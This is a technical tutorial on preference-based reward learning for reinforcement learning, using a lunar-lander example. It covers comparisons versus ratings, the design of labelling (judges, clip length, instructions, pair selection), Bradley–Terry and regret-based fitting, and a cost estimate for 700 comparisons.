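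*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) similarly found that, for problems with a single decision, comparisons have no provable advantage over ratings if people are equally biased and uncertain in both. The paper suggests that preference-based methods may succeed in practice because people's comparisons are less biased. Comparisons do have an advantage under some assumptions about how people rate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports cases in which a rating-based algorithm stays a constant distance from the best policy, while a comparison-based one does not have this limit.

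### Outliers and pooling

Comparisons can also help by discarding the size of a difference when that size is misleading. Suppose a logging fault adds 1,000 points to 1% of episodes, chosen at random. The fault raises both policies' averages by 10 points, so A is still ahead by 2. But the standard deviation of a single return rises from 5 to about 100, and averaging now requires about 13,000 episodes per policy. Majority voting requires about 54 pairs, because a false 1,000 decides only one vote, the same as a narrow win.

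| Method | Correct log | Fault in 1% of all episodes | Fault in 1% of B's episodes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare averages | 34 | about 13,000 | never reliable |
| Majority vote over pairs | 52 | 54 | 58 |
| Compare medians | 53 | 54 | 57 |

The numbers show how many episodes per policy are needed for a 95% chance of ranking A first. If the fault affects only B, the error is systematic. B's average rises to 18, and collecting more episodes makes the wrong ranking more certain. The vote still favours A because the fault changes few individual results.

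The medians have this resistance without using comparisons. If returns above 100 are impossible in the task, the designer can delete them and go back to averaging about 34 episodes. Comparisons are more useful when outliers are hard to recognise, or when the scale of the score varies in ways the designer can't correct.

Pooling episodes in one model can save far more episodes. Suppose A and B differ by 2 points only because A lands on the pad and B lands beside it. A designer with 20 such policies would need 34 episodes of each, or 680, to estimate every average separately. A model with one reward for landing on the pad could learn the difference from 34 landings on it and 34 beside it, whichever policies flew them. The saving comes from the shared model, not from the comparisons. Return decomposition, which fits per-step rewards to the scores, pools episodes in the same way. With either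 method, a model that can't represent something important will have a systematic error that more episodes don't remove.

### Experiments with numbers and comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from numerical rewards, using labels from a program with access to the true reward. In one condition, the program picked which of two segments had the higher total reward, and the model learned to predict these choices. In the other, the program gave each segment's exact total, and the model learned to predict it by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots. On Atari games, results differed clearly between the two conditions, but neither was consistently better.

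This result is consistent with the information argument. The totals contained everything that the comparisons did, but the data-processing inequality concerns the best possible use of the data, and fitting the totals with squared error may use them poorly. Christiano and colleagues think the robots' rewards varied so much in scale that the totals were hard to predict. In the Atari games they had clipped the rewards, so the model effectively predicted only their sign and the problem did not arise. The totals were exact in both settings, so the experiment is evidence about scale and not about noise.

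In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types of feedback in ten environments, with and without noise. The types included ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, and "descriptive" feedback, which gives a value to a group of similar states and actions. Each reward model learned from 10,000 pieces of feedback. As the noise grew, the learned reward's correlation with the true one fell more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptive feedback. Even without noise, other types of feedback often matched or beat comparisons.

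The noise in this experiment was in the underlying reward, so the simulated judge had no independent information about the behaviour. By the information argument, comparisons should therefore offer little protection. The ratings also had a fixed range, which removed most of the advantage that comparisons have with outliers. The results are weaker evidence about people, whose errors may not resemble added Gaussian noise. A more accurate reward model did not reliably produce a better policy. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained policy, perhaps because it made the model rely less on nearly equal pairs.

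Ratings have done well in other recent work. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on ratings of single episodes, from both simulated and human raters. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that a newer rating-based method can outperform preference-based ones on several simulated walking and running tasks, using simulated feedback. It also cites evidence that people find rating less effort than comparing, the opposite of what Christiano and colleagues found in some domains. The type of question may explain part of the difference, because choosing one of a few grades for a clip is probably easier than estimating a number between 0 and 100, and a comparison requires watching two clips.

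### When the better outcome was luck

Majority voting worked in the Gaussian example because the noise was symmetric and equally large for both policies, so the policy with the higher average also won more than half the pairs. When returns are skewed, the policy with the higher average can lose most comparisons. Suppose a safe policy always returns 1, while a risky policy returns 100 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The risky policy's average return is 5, but the safe policy wins 95% of comparisons. Each comparison is correct about which episode had the higher return, yet collecting more of them makes the designer more confident in the policy with the lower average.

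Averaging works well in this case. After 59 episodes, there is a 95% chance that the risky policy has received its large reward at least once, and one such reward in 59 episodes puts its average above 1.

A reward model that can tell the three outcomes apart may still rank the policies wrongly. The comparisons show only that 100 is better than 1 and 1 is better than 0. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit those comparisons, but they give the risky policy an average of 0.1 and the safe one 1. To rank the policies correctly, the model would have to make the rare outcome worth more than 20 times the safe one. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) makes the general point that the order of outcomes is enough to find the best policy in a deterministic task, but that under uncertainty the learner must also know how strong each preference is.

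Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, proved that the situation can be worse. If judges always prefer the episode with the higher return, there may be no unique best policy at all, because three policies can beat each other in a circle. For example, suppose that

- A always returns 3;
- B returns 6 with probability 0.4 and 2 otherwise;
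- C returns 4 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise.

A beats B in 60% of pairs, B beats C in 64%, and C beats A in 60%. The average returns for A, B and C are 3, 3.6 and 2.8, so B is best on average, but the win rates alone give no reason to prefer any of the three. Chen and colleagues avoid such cycles by assuming that some policy wins at least half its comparisons against every other. That policy may not have the highest average return, as the safe policy in the earlier example shows.

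Xu and colleagues instead assume that a policy with a higher average return wins more than half its comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in averages. They show that this holds in two cases. In the first, the task has no chance events, and a given policy always produces the same episode from a given start. Many of the simulated robots in published experiments follow fixed physics, which may be why these experiments seldom encounter the problem. In the second, the task can have chance events, but the probability that a judge picks an episode must rise linearly with its advantage in return.

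When comparing the safe and risky policies, such a judge might choose a return of 1 over 0 in only 50.5% of pairs, but 100 over 1 in 99.5%. The risky policy then wins 0.05 × 0.995 + 0.95 × 0.495 = 52% of the time, so the majority correctly favors it. Being 95% sure of this would take about 1,700 pairs. A person seems unlikely to answer so evenly when one result is plainly better, and a program that always picks the higher return would not.

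Asking judges which episode turned out better rewards luck. The designer should instead ask which way of acting they would rather see repeated many times, given what the agent could have known when it acted. In the card game, the clip could end when the player places the bet, before the deciding card is shown. A judge who knows that the hand wins 60% of the time can then approve the bet whether or not it would have won.

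This works only if the judge knows the odds, and nobody can tell from a single clip that a policy succeeds 5% of the time. For rare events, the judge could compare summaries of large batches of episodes, which restores the averaging that single comparisons leave out. With batches of 59, the risky policy would have the higher average 95% of the time.

Another option is to ask how much better one result is than the other. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asked people how much they would pay for the difference between two answers from a language model. The labellers reported, informally, that this took 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer. A model fitted to the amounts predicted reward differences with a 56% lower squared error than one fitted to the choices. Asking for amounts brings back one of the difficulties of scoring, because people may use different scales. The designer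 has to put their answers on a common scale before combining them.

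## Collecting comparisons

A reward model fitted to comparisons can only reflect what the judges saw and how they understood the question. The designer has to decide who judges, what they see, what to ask them, which pairs to show and how many.

### Who judges

The designer knows the task objective best, so their own judgements are the most direct evidence of it. Christiano and colleagues made all the comparisons themselves when they taught behaviours that had no existing reward. They made about 900 to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips and 800 to teach another robot to run on one leg, each in less than an hour.

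For most of the standard tasks, the researchers hired contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. On the simulated robots, a contractor's answer ranged from half as useful to just as useful as an answer from a program that knew the true reward. On Atari games, training with the contractors' answers often worked about as well as training with 40% fewer answers from the program. The researchers suspect that the gap came from mistakes, differences between contractors who worked on the same run, and an uneven pace, which concentrated the answers on a narrow range of behaviour. These figures are rough because each result with human answers comes from a single training run.

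A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text, can also make the comparisons. Large ones, such as Google's Gemini, take a description of the task and two images, and write an answer. Smaller *embedding models* convert an image and a sentence such as "open the door" into lists of numbers, and the similarity between the lists serves as a score. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports about 5 seconds per question for a large model and under 0.009 seconds for an embedding model. The contractors in 2017 took 3 to 5 seconds per answer, so a large model is no faster than a person, although it can run without breaks and in many copies at once. The embedding models are fast but too inaccurate to use alone. Policies trained only on their scores had no meaningful success at moving objects with a robot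 arm.

A designer who uses a model or a contractor to compare pairs should first judge a sample of them personally and check how often the answers match. If they match on 85 of 100 pairs, the true rate of agreement is probably between 76% and 91%. The disagreements may show that the instructions left something out.

### Segments or whole episodes

A whole episode shows the result, which is what the designer of an episodic task usually cares about. But it takes longer to watch than a short clip, and the person comparing episodes gives only one answer for all the steps.

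Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips for the robot tasks (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 1.7-second clips for Atari (25 steps). They found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Comparing single frames would have required many more answers for the same result. With very short clips, people needed time to understand the scene, while with longer clips the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest length at which the time grew proportionally. Another designer could find that length by timing a few dozen answers at several clip lengths.

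Short clips are efficient, but they can leave out what matters. In *Q\*bert*, the agent never learned to pass the first level from human answers, and the researchers think short clips of the game may be confusing. In episodic tasks, clips can also miss the decisive moment, which may last only a few steps. Lunar Lander runs at 50 frames per second, so a 1.5-second clip has 75 steps. A 300-step flight contains 226 possible clips of that length, and only one includes the final step, when the craft receives its touchdown score. Among 700 pairs of clips picked at random, the final step would appear about six times.

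Clips from the middle of a flight are also hard to judge. A fast descent may save fuel if the craft brakes in time or cause a crash if it doesn't, and the clip ends before the judge can tell which will happen. The designer can reserve a share of the clips for endings, or have the judge compare some whole flights, which last about 6 seconds each. Showing the judge the ending but fitting the model only to the middle is riskier. The model might learn which approaches tend to end well, but it would also learn from endings that were decided by luck.

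Longer clips don't help people judge things that the picture never shows. The original rewards for the simulated robots penalised large motor forces, and Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a viewer can't see them. For the lander, the software could print the speed on the screen.

Vision-language models often get much less information to judge from than people do. One earlier method showed them only the final image of each episode, so they couldn't distinguish a robot arm that moved straight to its target from one that took a long detour. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) draws the arm's path onto the final image as a line that darkens from start to end. With the line, label accuracy rose by about 15–20% on tasks such as opening a drawer. The model first describes how well each image meets the goal, and a second prompt asks it to choose based on that description.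 The line still gives little information about the arm's speed and none about force.

### What to ask

In 2017, contractors had instructions to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they could see. On Atari, they were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so they were not to favour an agent for having more lives left. Each contractor also had to play the game for five minutes before judging clips from it.

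The instructions then defined "better" for each task. For the one-legged robot, the first priority was moving to the right, and height decided near-ties. For a robot arm reaching for a dot, being close for part of the clip and far for the rest was worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. This rule affects which penalty the reward model must learn. If one arm is at distance 0 for half the clip and 10 for the other half, and another stays at 5, a penalty equal to the distance averages 5 for both. A penalty equal to the squared distance averages 50 for the first arm and 25 for the second, which matches the instruction.

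Instructions this precise are close to a reward written out in words. That was reasonable in an experiment meant to recover known rewards, but the results are weaker evidence about tasks where nobody can state the criteria. The wording can also improve on the original reward. Contractors who judged a four-legged robot were told to put standing upright first, and their answers trained it better than the program's answers did. The original reward's own bonus for staying upright was less useful.

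For the lander, the designer might ask labellers, "Which way of flying would you rather see repeated?" Labellers could be told to rank a crash below everything else, then consider whether the craft is heading for the pad, its tilt and its fuel use. The designer should also explain what to do when these conflict, or each labeller will choose their own weights.

Judges need two ways to decline a choice, "tie" and "can't tell", because the designer can't distinguish them if the only button is "no preference". In the 2017 procedure, "tie" meant that the clips looked about equally good, and the software recorded half a vote for each. "Can't tell" meant that the judge could not understand or evaluate a clip, and the software discarded the pair. As long as ties don't make up most of the data, they are useful because they push the model to give both clips similar totals.

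### Ratings and other kinds of answer

A comparison provides at most one bit of information and can't express that both clips are bad, as *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* points out. Choosing one of three grades provides at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Suppose a judge grades 20 clips and calls 7 good, 7 neutral and 6 bad. The grades put 7 × 7 + 7 × 6 + 7 × 6 = 133 pairs in order, while comparing the same 20 clips in ten separate pairs would order at most ten. But the 133 orderings are not independent, since one wrong grade affects 13 or 14 of them, and the grades don't distinguish between clips in the same class.

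Standards shift as the policy improves, so the paper's method changes the classes during training. It starts with several grades for poor behaviour, because most early behaviour is poor, and later merges them into one. In its user study, participants reported a low workload when rating two robot tasks, although results varied considerably between them. The paper also cites evidence that graded comparisons, from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", produce a better learned reward than plain choices.

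Judges can also demonstrate the task, correct a flawed attempt, or describe which kinds of situation are good. In simulations by Metz and colleagues, descriptions generally trained the best policies when the feedback contained no errors, though demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. The demonstrations and corrections came from expert policies, which a designer with a new task won't have. Descriptions are hard to collect from people because someone first has to group similar situations and present each group in a form that people can judge. Averaging the reward models from all six feedback types matched the best single type for one running robot, but did no better than the average type for a walking one.

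Comparisons are a reasonable default when differences are easy to see and raters' standards are likely to drift. Ratings suit long episodes, where watching two before each answer is slow. To also learn whether behaviour is good enough, a designer using comparisons could include a fixed reference clip, such as a barely acceptable landing, in some of the pairs.

### Which pairs to show

The simplest way to choose pairs for comparison is at random. Many random pairs add little information because the reward model can already predict which option a person will prefer. Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid such pairs by training three reward models and asking people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

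1. Each of the three models trains on its own random sample of the answers so far, drawn with replacement, so the models differ most where the data are thin.
2. The software draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show.
3. Each model adds up its rewards over both clips and converts the difference into a probability that the first clip wins. If the totals are 3.2 and 1.0, the difference is 2.2 and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²·²) = 0.90.
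4. The software computes the variance of the three probabilities for each pair and shows the judge the pairs with the highest variance.

The table gives four made-up pairs. The last column is for a different rule, explained below.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean plus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
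| Q | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| R | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| S | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.98 |

Selection by disagreement picks R first and S second. A judge's answer to R would show that at least one model is wrong. Another common rule, selection by entropy, picks pairs whose average prediction is closest to 0.5, so it ranks R and Q equally. But every model predicts about 0.5 for Q, and a judge would probably call it a tie.

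Christiano and colleagues found that selecting pairs by disagreement did worse than random choice on some tasks. They call it a crude approximation to selecting by the expected value of the answer, which is what a designer wants. Three models give only a rough estimate of uncertainty. Selecting by disagreement may also pick strange clips that the policy rarely produces, or several near-copies of the same question. Random choice is therefore a sensible baseline, and some random pairs are worth keeping in any case to measure how well the model predicts ordinary behaviour.

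A newer rule adds the mean of the predicted probabilities to their standard deviation and picks the pairs with the highest sums. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find pairs that combine high predicted reward with uncertainty. The rule was tested on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, where a program that knew the true reward gave 500 to 10,000 answers per task. The success rate averaged over training was 76.1% with the rule and 69.3% without it, and was higher with the rule on every task. More than a third of the total gain came from one task, sweeping an object into a hole, where the results varied widely between runs.

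In the table, the formula ranks S first and P second, although the models already agree about P. The result also depends on the order of the clips. Swapping the two clips in S changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and the sum falls from 0.98 to 0.58. The probability reflects only the gap between the two clips, so the first can look much better than the second even if both are poor. The method also ranks candidates from the agent's whole stored experience, whereas older methods rank a small batch. The improvement may come partly from this wider search.

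Both rules choose among clips that the agent has already produced. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) creates new ones by changing the environment, and one of its tests uses Lunar Lander with adjustable wind. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features, here vertical speed and horizontal position, and maintains a probability distribution over the weights. It samples several very different sets of weights, produces a good flight for each, and looks for the pair of flights whose comparison would most reduce uncertainty about the weights. With two equally likely sets of weights, a comparison provides one bit of information if they predict opposite answers and none if they predict the same answer. An outer search tries different wind strengths and keeps the one that gives the most informative pair.

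With ten simulated users, the correlation between the learned and true lander rewards passed 0.95 within four questions. This was a small task, because with two features there is little to learn beyond the ratio of their weights. Tung and colleagues also tested three methods with 25 people, asking each person six questions per task for each method. For moving a robot arm over a table without passing over electronics, the median correlation was 0.97 with their method, 0.75 with random movements in random environments, and 0.51 with a method that follows its current best guess. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. For a delivery robot choosing a route, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38, in the same order. People also found the method's questions easier to answer. The researchers had told participants what to prefer, so the study measured how well participants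 could communicate a known preference. The method needs a simulator that the designer can alter, a good list of features, and enough computing time to plan behaviour for many possible rewards.

### Sending only the hard pairs to a costlier judge

A designer with both a cheap judge and a good one can divide the pairs between them. Ghosh and colleagues use an embedding model to label every pair, then check each label against the current reward model.

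- If the reward model gives the labelled choice a high enough probability, the software accepts the label.
- If the probability is below 0.001, the software assumes that the label is wrong and reverses it.
- Pairs in between are uncertain, and some of them go to a person or a large vision-language model, as far as the budget allows.

The better judge's answers also train the embedding model, which improves the embedding model's labels. In the main experiments, the better judge labelled 250 pairs at the start. The software then sampled 128 pairs every 3,000 steps and sent at most 32 of them to the better judge. On eight robot-arm tasks, this method matched or beat PEBBLE, a widely used preference-based method, with 50–80% fewer answers from the better judge. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was the better judge, 10,000 of its answers worked about as well as 20,000 did without the embedding model. An embedding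 model adapted to opening doors also helped with opening drawers, where 2,500 answers from the better judge were enough to match PEBBLE's results with 25,000.

Sending uncertain pairs to the better judge worked better than sending random ones. But when the reward model is confidently wrong, it reverses correct labels and trains on the reversed versions, and the better judge never sees those pairs. Having a person review a few of the reversed pairs would be an easy way to check for this.

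### A costed plan for 700 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human answers per task for eight simulated robot tasks and nearly matched the results of training on the true reward. The number needed for other tasks depends mainly on how much the reward model has to learn. A handful of answers can be enough to learn two weights, while some of the robot-arm experiments used thousands. For the lander, 700 is a reasonable number to start with.

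The plan below assumes two labellers paid $20 an hour. The 4 seconds per short pair come from the 2017 study, and the other times are estimates for clips shown side by side.

| Work | Number | Time each | Total time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and practice | 2 people | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | $10 |
| Random clips of 1.5 seconds | 350 pairs | 4 seconds | 23 minutes | $8 |
| Last 3 seconds of a flight | 250 pairs | 7 seconds | 29 minutes | $10 |
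| Whole flights | 100 pairs | 15 seconds | 25 minutes | $8 |
| **Total** | **700 pairs** | | **about 1 hour 50 minutes** | **about $36** |

Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their robot comparisons from an untrained policy, which would be 175 here. The other 525 come during training, as the policy reaches new situations. The labellers therefore have to be available while the program runs, preferably in several short sessions. The designer should answer the first 50 pairs to find gaps in the instructions before paying labellers.

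Wages for 700 answers are a minor expense. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari answers took about 5 hours of work and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing. The designer's time to build the labelling page and write the instructions will probably cost more than the 700 answers. Using an embedding model to halve the number of answers would save at most $13. With the same mix of clips, 20,000 answers would take people about 37 hours and cost about $740, so halving the number would save about $370. Even then, the stronger reason to use an automatic judge may be that it can answer at any hour, so training never has to wait for a person.

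## Fitting a reward model to comparisons

After labelling, the designer has a list of pairs of clips and an answer for each pair. To turn these answers into a reward for every step, the designer needs a formula that links step rewards to choices and a way to measure how badly a candidate reward fits the answers.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Let S_A and S_B be the totals that the reward model gives to segments A and B, and let p be the probability that the labeller picks A. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the log-odds of picking A equal the difference between the totals:

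ln[p / (1 − p)] = S_A − S_B.

Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(S_B − S_A)).

Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 5 gives 0.99. Under this model, labellers are therefore more likely to choose the option with the lower total when the two totals are close.

The usual measure of fit is the *cross-entropy loss*,

L = −Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

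where the sum runs over all the pairs, and y is 1 if the labeller picked A, 0 if they picked B and 0.5 for a tie. Minimising this loss means finding the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable.

Suppose the model gives A a total of 3 and B a total of 1. The difference is 2, so p = 0.88. If the labeller picked A, the loss is −ln 0.88 = 0.13. If the labeller picked B, it is −ln 0.12 = 2.13. The gap between the two losses always equals the difference between the totals, so one wrong label on a pair with very different totals can raise the loss by more than many correct labels lower it. Some loss functions limit the effect of such errors.

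To reduce the loss, the software changes the totals in proportion to p − y. An answer that matches the model's prediction moves them by 0.12 units, and one that contradicts it moves them by 0.88, about seven times as much. If the model has a separate reward for each kind of step, the update raises the reward for every step in the chosen clip by the same amount and lowers the reward for every step in the other clip by that amount, so one comparison does not show which step mattered. Over many comparisons, if touching the pad appears mostly in winning clips and hovering appears equally in winning and losing clips, the reward for touching the pad rises and the changes to the reward for hovering roughly cancel.

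### What comparisons leave undetermined

Multiplying every reward by a positive number changes the probabilities but not the best policy. Doubling the totals in the example raises p from 0.88 to 0.98. Labellers' mistakes on close pairs therefore help set the scale of the rewards. If no answer contradicts the model, larger rewards always fit better, so the designer has to stop the fitting early or penalise large values.

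Adding the same number to every step is a more serious problem. When both clips have 75 steps, an extra 0.1 per step adds 7.5 to each total, and the difference stays the same. The comparisons therefore contain no evidence for or against the extra 0.1. But it can change the best policy when episodes vary in length:

| Episode | Steps | Return | Return with 0.1 more per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 | 5 | 7 |
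| Failure | 100 | 0 | 10 |

Both rewards fit the comparisons equally well, even though the first scores the success higher and the second scores the failure higher. The fitted model may therefore contain an accidental bonus for staying in the air, like the one from which the lander learned to hover.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) shows how badly this can hurt performance. People compared three-step clips of a delivery van on a grid, where an episode ends when the van reaches its destination or hits a sheep. A reward fitted to clips of equal length led to a score of −12.7, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. After the researchers added pairs in which some clips ended early, the same method scored close to 1.

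Those pairs work because the software pads a clip that ends early with extra steps whose reward is fixed at 0. If clip A has 40 real steps and 10 padding steps, and clip B has 50 real steps, an extra 0.1 per real step adds 4 to A's total and 5 to B's. This changes the difference between the totals, so the answers give evidence about the constant. Comparing whole episodes of different lengths has the same effect, which is a reason to keep the 100 whole flights in the lander plan. The padding assumes that labellers treat the time after an episode as worth nothing. Knox and colleagues doubt that this always holds, since an agent that finishes early may be free to do something else useful.

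Another remedy is to make all episodes the same length, for example by keeping the lander's episode running after touchdown. The constant then adds the same amount to every return, so it does no harm. Researchers have also shifted the rewards to average zero, limited them to a fixed range, or penalised large values. These last three methods set the constant without evidence that it is the right one. Shifting the average to zero, for instance, makes the constant depend on which clips the designer collected. When using one of these methods, it helps to check whether the trained policy ends episodes suspiciously early or late.

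Comparisons of single steps also leave the discount factor undetermined, because discounting affects only later steps.

### Do people judge by summed reward?

The Bradley–Terry formula compares clips by a quantity added up over each one, and most methods use reward. The summed reward ignores where a clip starts and where it leads. Suppose a car loses 100 points for hitting a wall and 5 for scraping it. In clip A, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip stops once a crash is unavoidable. In clip B, the car is about to crash but swerves and only scrapes the wall. Clip A has a total of 0 and clip B has −5, so the summed-reward model gives A a 99% chance of being the labeller's choice, although most people would surely pick B.

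Knox and colleagues, who use a similar example, propose that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour departs from the best possible behaviour. For each step,

regret = V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

where V*(s) is the best average return available from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the best average return available after taking action a there. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps, and the clip with less regret is more likely to win. When nothing is left to chance, the sum simplifies to

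regret = V*(start) − [total reward + V*(end)].

The car in clip A could have avoided all damage at the start and faces a loss of 100 at the end, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The car in clip B could not have avoided its scrape, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. The regret model therefore gives B a probability of almost 1 of being preferred.

The two models also differ when every step has the same reward. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both total −2. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because the agent has wasted two steps and must retrace them. The summed-reward model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, while the regret model gives the first 98%. Similarly, when the lander is scored only at touchdown, every clip from the middle of a flight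 totals 0.

To see which model fits people better, the researchers recruited crowdworkers for the delivery task and taught them its rewards as amounts of money. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They then measured the average loss on comparisons left out of the fitting:

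| Model of people's choices | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Free weights on start value, reward and end value | 0.55 |

The regret model fits better, but none of the models predicts individual answers well. Its loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the recorded answer roughly a 56% chance, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model. In the last model's fit, people weighted the value of the final state about as heavily as the reward in the clip, but the value of the starting state only about half as heavily, a difference the regret model doesn't capture.

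The regret model, which described people better, also led to better policies when data were scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, it reached near-optimal behaviour more often than the summed-reward model. With 180 or more, both always did. In simulations with chance outcomes, each model learned from 3,000 comparisons generated under its own assumption about how people choose. When a gamble gave a reward of 1,000 or −50 with equal probability, the regret model succeeded on all ten grids and the summed-reward model on none. Regret-based labellers judge the decision rather than its outcome, so luck does not affect their answers.

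The regret model assumes that labellers can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely for people with little experience of the task. It is also harder to fit, because the best achievable return changes whenever the candidate reward does. Knox and colleagues approximated this return by solving the task in advance for many random rewards and reusing the resulting policies. This worked on small grids with rewards that were weighted sums of known features, but the summed-reward model remains the practical choice for most larger tasks. It may also do less harm when it is the wrong model. In simulations, fitting it to regret-based answers worked better than fitting the regret model to answers based on summed reward.

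### Using a learned advantage as a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why that mistake often does little harm. If people judge by regret but the software assumes they judge by summed reward, the fitted step values approximate the *optimal advantage*, which is regret with the sign reversed. It is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one.

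Suppose an agent trains on these values as if they were rewards. If the highest value in every state is exactly 0, the best possible return from every state is also 0, and the agent gets it only by always taking a best action. The best policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. The immediate feedback on each action also makes learning easier. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the true reward.

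The fitted values contain errors, and the highest value in a state is seldom exactly 0. If each step around a four-step loop has a value of 0.05, an agent without discounting gains 0.2 per lap and never finishes the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode even when the task is to keep going. In 1,080 runs on small grids, the researchers compared training on the fitted values with taking the highest-valued action in each state. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which did better.

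Padding the clips that end early moved the highest values closer to 0, but not all the way. Taking the highest-valued action directly avoids the problem, since adding a constant to every action's value doesn't change which is highest. This is one of several methods that need no separate reward model. A learned advantage also depends on the conditions in which people judged the clips. If the lander gets a stronger engine, a reward for landing gently still makes sense, but a reward for firing the engine at a certain height may not.

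### Weighted sums, trees and neural networks

The designer must also choose what kind of function to fit. A weighted sum multiplies a few chosen features, such as speed and tilt, by fitted weights and adds the results. A tree uses a series of yes-or-no rules to sort steps into final groups, called *leaves*, and gives every step in a leaf the same reward. A neural network can learn almost any pattern from the raw readings, but even a small one for the lander, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, has about 10,000 adjustable numbers.

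| Model | Data need | How to inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Lowest, if the features are right | Read the weights |
| Tree | 250 to 1,000 comparisons in the aircraft tests below | Read the rules and trace each reward to its data |
| Neural network | About the same in those tests, often more for complex tasks | Test its outputs on examples |

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) compared trees with networks on three simulated aircraft tasks. Its method builds a tree in four stages.

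1. The software fits one estimated return to each episode, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. It spreads each return evenly over the episode's steps, and gives each leaf the average for the steps in it. If a leaf contains six steps from an episode worth 2 per step and two from an episode worth 0.5, its reward is (6 × 2 + 2 × 0.5)/8, or about 1.6.
3. It repeatedly adds the rule that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong.
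4. It removes rules that contribute little.

For each task, a program that knew the true reward made 1,000 comparisons among 200 episodes. Each learned reward's performance loss is on a scale where 0 matches a policy trained on the true reward and 1 matches a random policy. The networks' median losses were 0.00 for flying in formation, −0.03 for chasing another aircraft and 0.01 for landing. The trees' were 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05, in the same order. The negative loss means the learned reward trained a better policy than the true reward did, perhaps because it gave more useful guidance along the way.

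Trees did worst on formation flying, where the true reward was a weighted sum. This is plausible because a tree can only approximate a smooth slope with steps, while a weighted sum would have matched it exactly. Neither trees nor networks performed much worse with only a quarter of the comparisons, or with up to about 20% of the answers wrong. The gap between them usually narrowed as the conditions got harder.

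The trees had about 20 leaves, few enough for a person to read. The best tree for the chase task had correctly learned to penalise flying below an altitude of 50. The researchers could trace this penalty to 30 steps in four episodes, and to 49 comparisons that all favoured the episode that stayed higher. But the tree had missed the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, and the lowest distance in any of its rules was 43.3. A designer who finds such a gap can collect comparisons to fill it. With a network, the same fault would probably show up only in the trained policy's behaviour.

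For the lander, a weighted sum is a reasonable first model because speed, tilt and position are already measured. A network is more useful when the inputs are images or the designer does not know which features matter.

### Using the strength of a preference

The Bradley–Terry loss treats slight and strong preferences the same way. ResponseRank, by Kaufmann and colleagues, adds signals of preference strength, such as how quickly the labeller answered or how many labellers agreed. These signals are hard to compare across people, because some labellers may answer faster than others. The method therefore groups the comparisons, for example by labeller, and ranks them by strength only within each group.

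The model then has to reproduce the ranking. Suppose a labeller answered two comparisons, the first with a stronger preference. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences in total reward between the chosen and rejected clips. The method adds a fixed value of 0 at the bottom of the ranking and uses the probability

P = e^d₁ / (e^d₁ + e^d₂ + 1) × e^d₂ / (e^d₂ + 1).

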